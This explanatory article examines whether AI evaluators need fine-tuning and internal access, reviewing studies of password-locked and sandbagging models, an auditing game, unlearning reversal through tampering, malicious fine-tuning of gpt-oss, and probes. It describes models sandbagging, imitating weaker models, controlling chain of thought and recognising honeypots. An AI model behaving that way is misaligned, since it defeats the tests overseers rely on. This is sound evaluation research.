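# Do AI evaluations need fine-tuning and access to model internals, and what would that require of evaluation infrastructure?

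## What evaluators test and the kinds of access they can have

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model that informs a decision, such as whether to release the model, what protections to put around it, or how far to believe its developer's account of it. Developers test their own models and let outsiders, including government institutes and independent testing organisations, test some of them. The outsiders mostly have black-box access, which means they send the model prompts and read its answers. Many researchers think evaluators also need to be able to train the model further and look at the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Whether evaluators need this access depends a good deal on what the test is for.

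Evaluations support claims about a model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing the code to exploit it. Propensities are what it tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving the person it works for. Safeguards are the training that makes it refuse harmful requests and the filters that screen prompts and answers. Evaluators test whether a determined person can get past them.

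A single answer can bear on more than one of these claims, which makes it hard to interpret. If an evaluator asks for a working exploit and gets an apology, the model may be unable to write one, its safety training may have produced a refusal, or a separate filter may have replaced its answer. The cause matters to an evaluator, even if it doesn't matter to a customer, because a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) can defeat a refusal but can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Developers can help evaluators distinguish these cases without giving access to the model's internals, by lending them a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

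### One prompt through a model

When a language model is given the prompt "The capital of France is", software first cuts the text into word fragments called tokens. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which might become "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers in sequence. Each layer combines them with its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and passes the result to the next layer.

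The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. They belong to this one prompt: another prompt produces different activations from the same weights. At the end of the stack come the logits, one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, with " Paris" presumably near the top. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

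Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A sampling algorithm then picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. A chat user sees only the chosen tokens, not the other candidates or their probabilities.

Nothing so far has changed the weights. Training does that. It needs a loss function, a formula that gives a high number when the output is far from what the trainer wants and a low one when it is close. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

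$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Fine-tuning is this same procedure applied to a model that has already had its main training. In the supervised version the trainer supplies examples of good answers; with reinforcement learning the trainer supplies a reward for good behaviour instead; and a trainer with more freedom can write the loss function too.

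An evaluator may also want gradients without training the model. The gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt, instead of the weights, shows which changes to the prompt would make a chosen output more likely, which is very useful for finding jailbreaks.

### Why a failed test proves so little

If a model exploits a software flaw during a test, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found how to bring it out. Efforts to bring out an ability are called elicitation and include better prompts, software tools, extra attempts and fine-tuning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can put a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) calls this a commonplace.

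In symbols, let $s(e)$ be the score that a model reaches under elicitation method $e$, let $E_{\text{tried}}$ be the methods that the evaluator tried, and let $E_{\text{all}}$ be all the methods there are. Then

$$\max_{e \in E_{\text{tried}}} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E_{\text{all}}} s(e)$$

The test measures the best performance evaluators reach with the elicitation methods they try. Most safety decisions depend on the best performance any method could reach, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached that point. As far as capability goes, the whole case for wider access is that it lets evaluators try more methods.

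The way evaluators elicit a model's capabilities can greatly change the result. When GPT-4 Turbo was first tested on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, that it was given. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart report that it then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The model is now old, but the lesson that elicitation matters still applies. The example doesn't show that elicitation requires deep access, because scaffolding can be added without access to the weights.

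A capability score therefore means little without a description of how the testers got it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a score without those details as a claim about a testing configuration, not about a model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, state the elicitation conditions, and expect independent parties to do elicitation that the developers cannot.

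How much the missing upper bound matters depends on the threat. If the concern is misuse by people, evaluators only need to establish the most a model can do with methods that attackers could use. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle meet this standard, provided they are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A helpful-only model or the right to fine-tune gives evaluators that advantage as long as attackers have neither, but they lose it if someone steals the weights.

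That limit does not apply when the worry is the model's own conduct, because a model might use its abilities better than its evaluators managed to. It might also sandbag, which means performing below its ability on a test. Fine-tuning is a proposed remedy, but Barnett and Thiergart object that it needs examples of the task done well, and none exist for abilities beyond those of any human. Mahran proves that if a model imitates a weaker model exactly, no test of its behaviour can tell the two apart. The theorem does not show how often real models come close to such imitation. It also does not rule out fine-tuning as a remedy, because in Mahran's framework a model with altered weights counts as a different subject.

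The same asymmetry affects claims about safeguards and propensities. One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but a week of failed attempts proves only that these testers did not break it in a week. To test propensities, evaluators sometimes use honeypots, which are staged situations in which a model could do harm and seemingly get away with it. Bad behaviour in a honeypot is evidence of a bad disposition, but good behaviour might only mean that the model recognised the test. Unfortunately, before a release a developer needs the negative claims, namely that the model lacks a dangerous capability, would not misbehave, and has safeguards that nobody will get past.

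### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what each kind of access allows. With black-box access, which is limited to prompts and answers, an evaluator can run test sets, write attacks by hand, search automatically for harmful prompts by trial and error, and try attacks that worked on another model. Grey-box access adds partial information beyond the answers, most commonly token probabilities. Token probabilities speed up a search because they show whether a prompt is getting closer to success even while the visible answer stays the same.

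White-box access gives evaluators full use of a model's weights, activations and gradients. They can compute attacks from the gradients instead of guessing at them. They can also run latent-space attacks, which disturb the activations directly, without having to find a prompt that would do so. Full access also lets them fine-tune the model without restriction and do interpretability research, which tries to work out what the model's internal computations represent. Casper and colleagues add a further category, outside-the-box information, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This information helps evaluators decide where to look and trace a fault back to the dataset or decision that caused it, though it doesn't let them run the model.

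The case for giving evaluators access to gradients is strongest for finding attacks. Unguided search over possible prompts is generally hopeless because there are too many of them, and gradient methods find gibberish strings that a human tester would never think to type. But Casper and colleagues observe that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, came from running a gradient method on an open model and transferring the resulting attacks. They rightly take this as proof that white-box methods are powerful, but it also shows that evaluators with only black-box access to a model can sometimes use attacks developed with white-box access to another.

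Without access to internals, an evaluator who wants to know why a model gave some answer can vary the input and watch what changes, or ask the model. Casper and colleagues cite research that found problems with both approaches. Methods that vary the input often fail to identify which features caused the output, and a developer can exploit them to make a harmful decision look innocent. The reasons language models give for their answers tend not to match the process that produced them. A system can therefore pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased.

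Evaluators in 2026 can often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which Casper and colleagues could not count on. This does not solve the problem, because written reasoning is still output, and a model that can control it can leave things out. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and more capable of controlling its own chain of thought.

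Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to illustrate how access to internals could help evaluators. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. Without this access, the evaluator can only collect examples of the model's answers and find no pandering in them. With the model's activations, the evaluator could train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe can't do this, the model seems not to represent the difference, and so cannot adjust its answers to it.

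This is better evidence than a collection of examples, but it still cannot prove that something is absent, because a better probe might find what the first one missed. Mahran states formally that a probe cannot establish absence where it merges distinct internal states. White-box access lets evaluators run more tests, of different kinds, and the claim of absence gets stronger as those tests find nothing, though it is never proved. Casper and colleagues describe interpretability methods as imperfect, and white-box access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. Their paper surveys techniques and does not compare audits of the same model by teams with different access.

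### Using the weights without having them

Developers can give evaluators white-box access without handing over the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes the model as information, a file that people can copy and pass on, from the model as a tool, which people can use without ever seeing the file. A developer can't take back the file once it has been shared, but can limit, monitor and withdraw use of the tool. Shevlane was mainly concerned with how to offer AI to customers safely, but he also applied the idea to outside scrutiny. A researcher could send the developer an interpretability program, and the developer could run it on the model and return the results.

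Bucknall and Trager studied what access such researchers would need. They divided access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information about the model, then reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, but the interviewees expected that to change and wanted to go beyond purely behavioural tests. The scheme also shows how finely a developer can divide access. For example, a developer can let a researcher switch off part of a model and observe the effect without seeing the values in that part, or train a probe on activations without reading them.

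Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which an evaluator can run any process on a model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, it permits every other technique that full white-box access permits. "White-box" therefore describes the operations an evaluator can perform, regardless of who holds the weights. Offering all those operations without leaking the weights is a hard engineering problem, and much of the dispute over access is about whether developers can do this.

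### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines access to the model with information about it and time to work on it. It proposes three levels, each of which includes the one before it, and matches them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

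| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, snapshots from training, filters on or off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the sensitive topics in the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, choice of sampling algorithm, filter responses | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
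| AL3 | White-box: full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, direct access to filters | Comprehensive, such as a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 requires more than evaluators have sometimes received. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They say they relied on public information, and private arrangements may have gone further.

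The boundaries between these levels are not settled. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and treat it as white-box only when it uses a custom loss function. The later usage seems more sensible, because a company can accept a file of training examples, do the training itself and return a model to query without revealing any gradients. OpenAI was already selling such a service for GPT-3.5. But a reader who sees that an evaluator had "grey-box access" still has to ask exactly what that included. After a meeting of around 40 specialists in May 2026, the British defence think tank RUSI reported in *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* that there was still no shared operational definition of access.

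Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, don't fit neatly into this scheme. Evaluators and attackers with enough computing power both have the deepest level of access to the model itself. This is not quite AL3, since the training data and internal test reports may remain secret. RUSI (2026) left open models out of its study of secure third-party access, which is reasonable because their weights are already public. But publication makes thorough evaluation more important. Attackers can now fine-tune the model too, so a misuse test without fine-tuning omits something they will certainly try. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends that developers finish their elicitation testing before release, because no control remains afterwards. Researchers have also been free to try white-box methods on open models, and much of the evidence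 on what those methods add comes from this work.

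## Fine-tuning a model to find out what it can do

Fine-tuning is an unusual kind of test because it changes the model under test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find bugs in software trains it briefly on finding bugs, then checks how much better it has become. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Collect tasks and set some of them aside. The model never trains on these, so it can't pass the final test by memorising answers.
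2. Choose between supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are good answers from a person or a stronger model, and reinforcement learning, which only needs a way to score the model's own answers.
3. Train the model, saving copies of it along the way.
4. Test the copies on the tasks set aside. Ideally, put a second, well-understood model through the same training for comparison.

The meaning of a higher score depends on why the evaluator trained the model. Sometimes the evaluator only wants to remove refusals, and so rewards the model for complying with harmful requests. The result is a helpful-only model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to gpt-oss before OpenAI published its weights. They brought its refusal rate close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks.

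Another aim is to recover an ability that prompting misses, either because nobody has found the right prompt or because the model is sandbagging. For this the evaluator wants as little training as possible, so that any improvement comes from what the model could already do. Evaluators also fine-tune to simulate an attacker, such as someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights, or a customer who is allowed to fine-tune the model. In that case more training is better, up to the amount the attacker could do.

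### Recovering a hidden ability

To check whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them, and few natural examples exist. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built some for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning without the password, and measured how much of the performance seen with the password came back.

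Most of these password-locked models had about seven billion parameters, or weights. The hidden skill was writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code or answering multiple-choice exam questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Performance at explaining mistakes in code improved quickly but never reached the level that the password unlocked.

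Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the other branches, and it could even unlock abilities locked with a different password. But demonstrations from a subject in which the model's abilities were not locked did little to unlock the rest.

Bad demonstrations limited how much performance the locked models recovered, and adding more of them didn't help. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The result also supports Barnett and Thiergart's worry about abilities beyond any human's.

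Password locks may be easy to remove with fine-tuning only because they were added that way. To test this, the same researchers trained some tiny models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still not very much. A harder problem is that a password lock follows a simple rule. A model that hides an ability for some other reason might do so in a more complicated way, and its strong behaviour might be harder to bring out than in a model that researchers have specially trained to show it.

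### Finding out which models are hiding something

Greenblatt and colleagues knew what their models were hiding, but a real evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an experiment closer to that situation with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment, a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged unless they received a password. Cedar did so on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, and had padded the third, a small model, to look like a larger one.

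The blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which of the five models were sandbagging, without training them. It got one of the five right. It suspected all three honest models, and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The blue team had relied mainly on black-box methods. It read transcripts, with the help of AI tools, to look for mistakes that seemed deliberate. But Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. The team also tried many different prompts, on the theory that the right one would improve a sandbagging model more than an honest one. Some, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model at all, but seemingly random prompts often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the sandbaggers. The padded model looked suspicious partly because the team expected it to be more capable than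 it was.

Probes did somewhat better. The blue team trained them to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and they gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But they also gave high readings for double negatives in one of the honest models, and they didn't work on Oak. The team couldn't find a convincing way to check the probes, so it largely ignored a correct warning about Cedar.

These methods had worked better in a trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. Black-box methods caught one of the two sandbaggers, raised some suspicion of the other and produced no false alarms. Reading transcripts can therefore be useful, though it can fail against a model deliberately trained to evade it. Today's models would probably be easier to catch without such training, but Taylor and colleagues say they can't give strong assurances of this.

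In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It took one correct answer from a stronger model, trained the suspected model on it repeatedly, and measured the improvement on the rest of the test. Cedar improved a great deal, and the team correctly changed its mind about it. The team also dropped its suspicion of one honest model. It had rightly suspected Oak before, but it had no time to train Oak on a hacking exercise and used other tasks instead. Oak's hacking didn't improve, so the team wrongly decided that Oak was probably honest. The team's final score was two out of five.

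A later analysis, by people who knew the answers, found that training on one hacking exercise would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. A single demonstration from the right task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training them not to refuse restored none of it, although earlier studies had found that this sometimes works. This matters for evaluators who have a helpful-only model but can't fine-tune it themselves, because a sandbagging model that gives plausible wrong answers isn't refusing, so removing its refusals may change nothing.

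A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding its abilities, because honest models improve too. One honest model gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the small reference model also improved on some reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers train models on the relevant tasks before measuring dangerous capabilities. This seems right if the evaluator only needs to know how dangerous the model is. An evaluator who also wants to know whether the model was sandbagging, which would be alarming in itself, needs other evidence.

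The final game had only two sandbaggers, both built from the same original model, and one blue team, so we can't estimate from its results how often any method succeeds. The results do show that evaluators with training access can still reach the wrong answer if they train on the wrong task or run out of time.

### Does fine-tuning teach an ability or reveal it?

The main objection to fine-tuning as a test is that the model might learn the ability during the test. Suppose a model can't write exploits, and an evaluator trains it on exploits until it can. The developer can fairly reply that the evaluator has built a different model from the one being released.

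The best reason to think that fine-tuning reveals a skill rather than teaching it is that very small amounts of training shouldn't be able to teach much. If a model trains on one solved programming problem and then solves hundreds of different ones, it must have had most of the skill already. The password-locked models support this, because researchers could independently verify how capable they were, and a few demonstrations usually brought their scores close to that level.

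But a small amount of fine-tuning can sometimes teach a model something new. In the auditing game's tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always played the same way, so a model trained on a single winning game could win every time by repeating the moves. Honest models did improve dramatically, mostly to near 100%. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by 35. If the blue team had taken the whole gain from training as the amount Oak was hiding, it would have overestimated that amount by 22 points.

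Even poor demonstrations can raise a score. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the same weak model that the locked models already imitated. The locked models should have learned nothing from this, but their scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

The training method also doesn't settle whether fine-tuning taught a model a new ability or brought out one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each do either. Good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it wouldn't have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more common. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to formalise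 the distinction mathematically, with operational definitions and toy models. Neither paper yet provides a routine test that an evaluator could run on a suspect model.

An evaluator can vary the amount of training and compare the suspect model with a reference model. In an example with invented numbers, the evaluator has 200 held-out tasks and a reference model of similar size to the suspect that very probably lacks the ability.

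| Demonstrations | Suspect's score | Reference's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 21% |
| 8 | 61% | 24% |
| 64 | 64% | 35% |
| 512 | 66% | 58% |

Before training, the two models look the same. After eight demonstrations the suspect has gained 39 points and the reference 3, so the suspect has gained 36 points more:

$$(61 - 22) - (24 - 21) = 36$$

Chance can't explain a difference this large. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 3 points here. The reference's small gain could easily be noise, but the suspect's gain is too large for that. The suspect then barely improves with more training, as we would expect if the first few demonstrations released an ability it already had. The reference improves gradually as it sees more examples, which suggests it is learning.

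If the evaluator had tried only 512 demonstrations, both models would have gained around 40 points, and the evaluator would have learned almost nothing about which one had been hiding an ability. The 512-demonstration row is still useful because it shows that anyone with 512 good examples and the right to fine-tune could get the reference model to 58%, whether or not it had the ability to begin with.

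If the suspect's curve had looked like the reference's, the test would have found no sign of a hidden ability. If both models had improved sharply after eight demonstrations, the training might have fixed something minor, such as the format of the answers, and the evaluator would have no grounds for singling out the suspect. If neither had improved even after 512 demonstrations, the ability might be absent, or the training might have failed. The evaluator could check by giving the same training to a password-locked model, which is known to have a hidden ability. If the training didn't unlock that model, its failure on the suspect wouldn't show that the ability is absent.

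The weak point of this test is the reference model. More capable models may learn faster, so a steep curve could come from a model that isn't sandbagging. In the auditing game, the trusted reference had 8 billion parameters and the sandbaggers had 70 billion. Ideally, the reference would match the suspect model and be known not to sandbag, but an evaluator who had such a model would have little need for the test.

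How much the objection matters depends on who might use the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out without supplying the capability itself. For translation, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. This definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which is sensible for a model that people can only prompt. But an attacker who can fine-tune won't care whether the training taught the ability or revealed it. To assess that threat, the evaluator needs to know how much the training costs and how good the resulting model is.

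### When there are no demonstrations

For many dangerous tasks evaluators can recognise success but can't demonstrate it. Reinforcement learning is the natural choice for these, but it can only reward good answers that the model actually produces. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In one method that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model produced 640 answers in each round and was then trained on the best 64. If a locked model got one answer in 10,000 right, only about 6% of rounds would contain a correct answer. Even in those rounds, nearly all of the 64 answers used for training would be wrong.

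The experimental results are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain mistakes, if the locked model was imitating a reasonably competent model. It did worse on maths, where the imitated model was so bad that there were few correct answers to reward. It recovered nothing from a model that had learned to produce random text when it didn't see the password.

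A model might also underperform deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some models trained to underperform kept doing so even when reinforcement learning rewarded success, whereas supervised training on good examples quickly restored the ability. If reward fails to rise during reinforcement learning, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators most need reinforcement learning for tasks where they have no good examples, so they can't use supervised training to check.

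Taylor and colleagues point out that models that reason at length before answering often have their own style of reasoning, which supervised training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. The score might then fall for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Simulating an attacker

Developers sometimes use further training, called unlearning, to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how hard it is for an attacker with the model's weights to recover that knowledge. They used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, and tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%. They then tried five attacks that used prompts and six tampering attacks, which change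 a model's weights or activations.

The table gives the scores for the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
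| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Before the attacks, all four methods seem to have worked well, with scores close to guessing. Fine-tuning reversed most of that effect. At most 16 training steps and 128 examples were enough to recover more than 30 points from every method that left the model working well. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted fine-tuning much better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

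Fine-tuning probably revealed knowledge the models still had, rather than teaching it to them again, because the scores recovered with very little training and stopped at about the original model's level. The evidence is less clear than with the passwords, since the attackers trained the models on biology papers, possibly including some from the collection used for the unlearning, and the models could have relearned a little from them.

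Che and colleagues simulated an attacker with modest means. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated a much stronger one, with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the team removed the model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could at dangerous biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

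The training produced large gains on some biology tests. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest.

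The hacking results were much less impressive. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. Its score on harder challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. It couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Many of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and it had already had plenty of training on those problems.

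Wallace and colleagues also tested a helpful-only version by itself, and they attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to the web browser. An evaluator with a helpful-only version and a good browsing tool might therefore have found much of the same ability without fine-tuning, which suggests that not every serious evaluation needs deep access.

OpenAI used the results in deciding to publish the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss added little to the risk from other open models. They fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could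 do with the others. That would exaggerate the risk gpt-oss added, which strengthens their conclusion that it added little, but it also makes the study a weaker guide to how dangerous open models were in general.

The absolute result is harder to rely on. Wallace and colleagues say they might have missed the model's full potential for several reasons, including that they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not train the model further on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Even with a budget in the millions, fine-tuning gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. An outside evaluator would also struggle to repeat the exercise, because it used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software and some of its private data.

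The cost of fine-tuning varies widely with its purpose. The blue team in the auditing game could fully unlock a sandbagging model with one transcript, and its main constraint was staff time. Che and colleagues found their tampering attacks cheaper to run than the best prompt attacks. Outside evaluators can therefore probably afford the computing needed to recover a hidden ability, as long as somebody gives them permission to train the model. Simulating a well-funded attacker is expensive, and developers are much better placed to do it.

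*TamperBench* (2026) is meant to make these tests easier to compare. It collects fine-tuning attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures both how harmful and how capable a model is after tampering. Evaluators need both measurements because a model that never refuses poses little threat if the attack has also made it incompetent.

### If no user can fine-tune the model

If a model is sandbagging, what it can do after fine-tuning matters to the public even when its developer keeps the weights secure and sells only prompt access. The model already has the ability and might use it without further training, so its score after fine-tuning is closer to the truth than its score before.

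The argument for fine-tuning is less direct when the developer has suppressed some knowledge through unlearning or safety training. Evaluators can't try every prompt, and attackers will invent new ones. Che and colleagues propose testing models the way engineers often test structures, under more stress than they expect in use. If fine-tuning can't bring the knowledge back, it seems unlikely that a prompt will.

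On 64 of the 65 models from the unlearning experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. In a tougher check against private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the research team had never seen, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. The fine-tuned score was therefore usually at least as high as what an unknown prompt could achieve, but it was not a guaranteed ceiling. All of these models also came from the same small Llama model.

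Tampering gives a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can do, but the estimate can be far too high. With Representation Rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the score to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer whose customers can only send prompts might reasonably say that 66% is too high an estimate of the danger. Milder tampering, such as pruning (removing some of the weights) or fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, better predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues added tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the result of the worst prompt attack, the correlation between its predictions and the actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83, a modest improvement.

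For a closed model, a high score after fine-tuning mainly shows that the suppressed knowledge is still in the weights. How worrying this is depends on whether someone might steal the weights, whether the developer later sells fine-tuning to customers, and how confident the developer is that nobody will find a better prompt. A low score after serious attempts at fine-tuning is more valuable because it gives some reassurance about all three.

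## Reading and changing a model's internal states

Fine-tuning is a good way to find out what a model can do but a poor way to find out what it tends to do, because the training changes those tendencies. To study tendencies, evaluators can leave the weights unchanged and read the model's activations while it answers, or change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Reading and changing a model's internal states doesn't always require full white-box access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that several useful techniques work with the activations of individual layers, so a developer could support them with grey-box access. Tracing a behaviour through the whole network requires more access.

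### Linear probes

The simplest kind of probe is a linear one. To build one that detects dishonesty, an evaluator collects honest and dishonest statements, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer. For each token these form a long list of numbers, $h$. The evaluator then finds a list of coefficients, $w$, and a constant, $b$, that separate the honest statements from the dishonest ones as well as possible. The probe's score for a new piece of text is

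$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient, adds up the results and the constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with coefficients 1, 0.5 and 2 and a constant of −1.5. The total would be 1 and the score 0.73, which the evaluator would read as "probably dishonest".

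Probes fail most often on text unlike their training examples. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be what the evaluator meant to detect. If all the dishonest examples were short false statements about geography, the probe might be useless on a long hacking transcript. In the sandbagging game, one model's double negatives set off the honesty probes. Evaluators can check a probe on new kinds of text, but not on every kind that might matter.

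A harder problem is that nobody has the right answers for what a model "knows". People label statements by whether they are true, so when the model has a fact wrong, the label doesn't match what the model represents as true. A probe trained on such labels might also have learned what most people would say, which usually agrees with the truth. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using only facts that the model reliably gets right, but that doesn't help much with a state such as an intention to deceive.

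Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information. The model might not use it. To find out whether it does, the evaluator has to change the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, the evaluator must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without any labels. It is a separate network, which researchers train on a large collection of the model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a set of features $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

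$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a common version, the training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. Since the network can use only a few features for each token, it does best if each one represents something that comes up repeatedly.

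The output is a very long list of unlabelled features. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model, describes a feature that was active on boilerplate and nonsensical text. The feature made the token "lorem" more likely, which begins the standard pseudo-Latin placeholder text, and the researchers labelled it "machine-generated text". A language model wrote most of the other labels.

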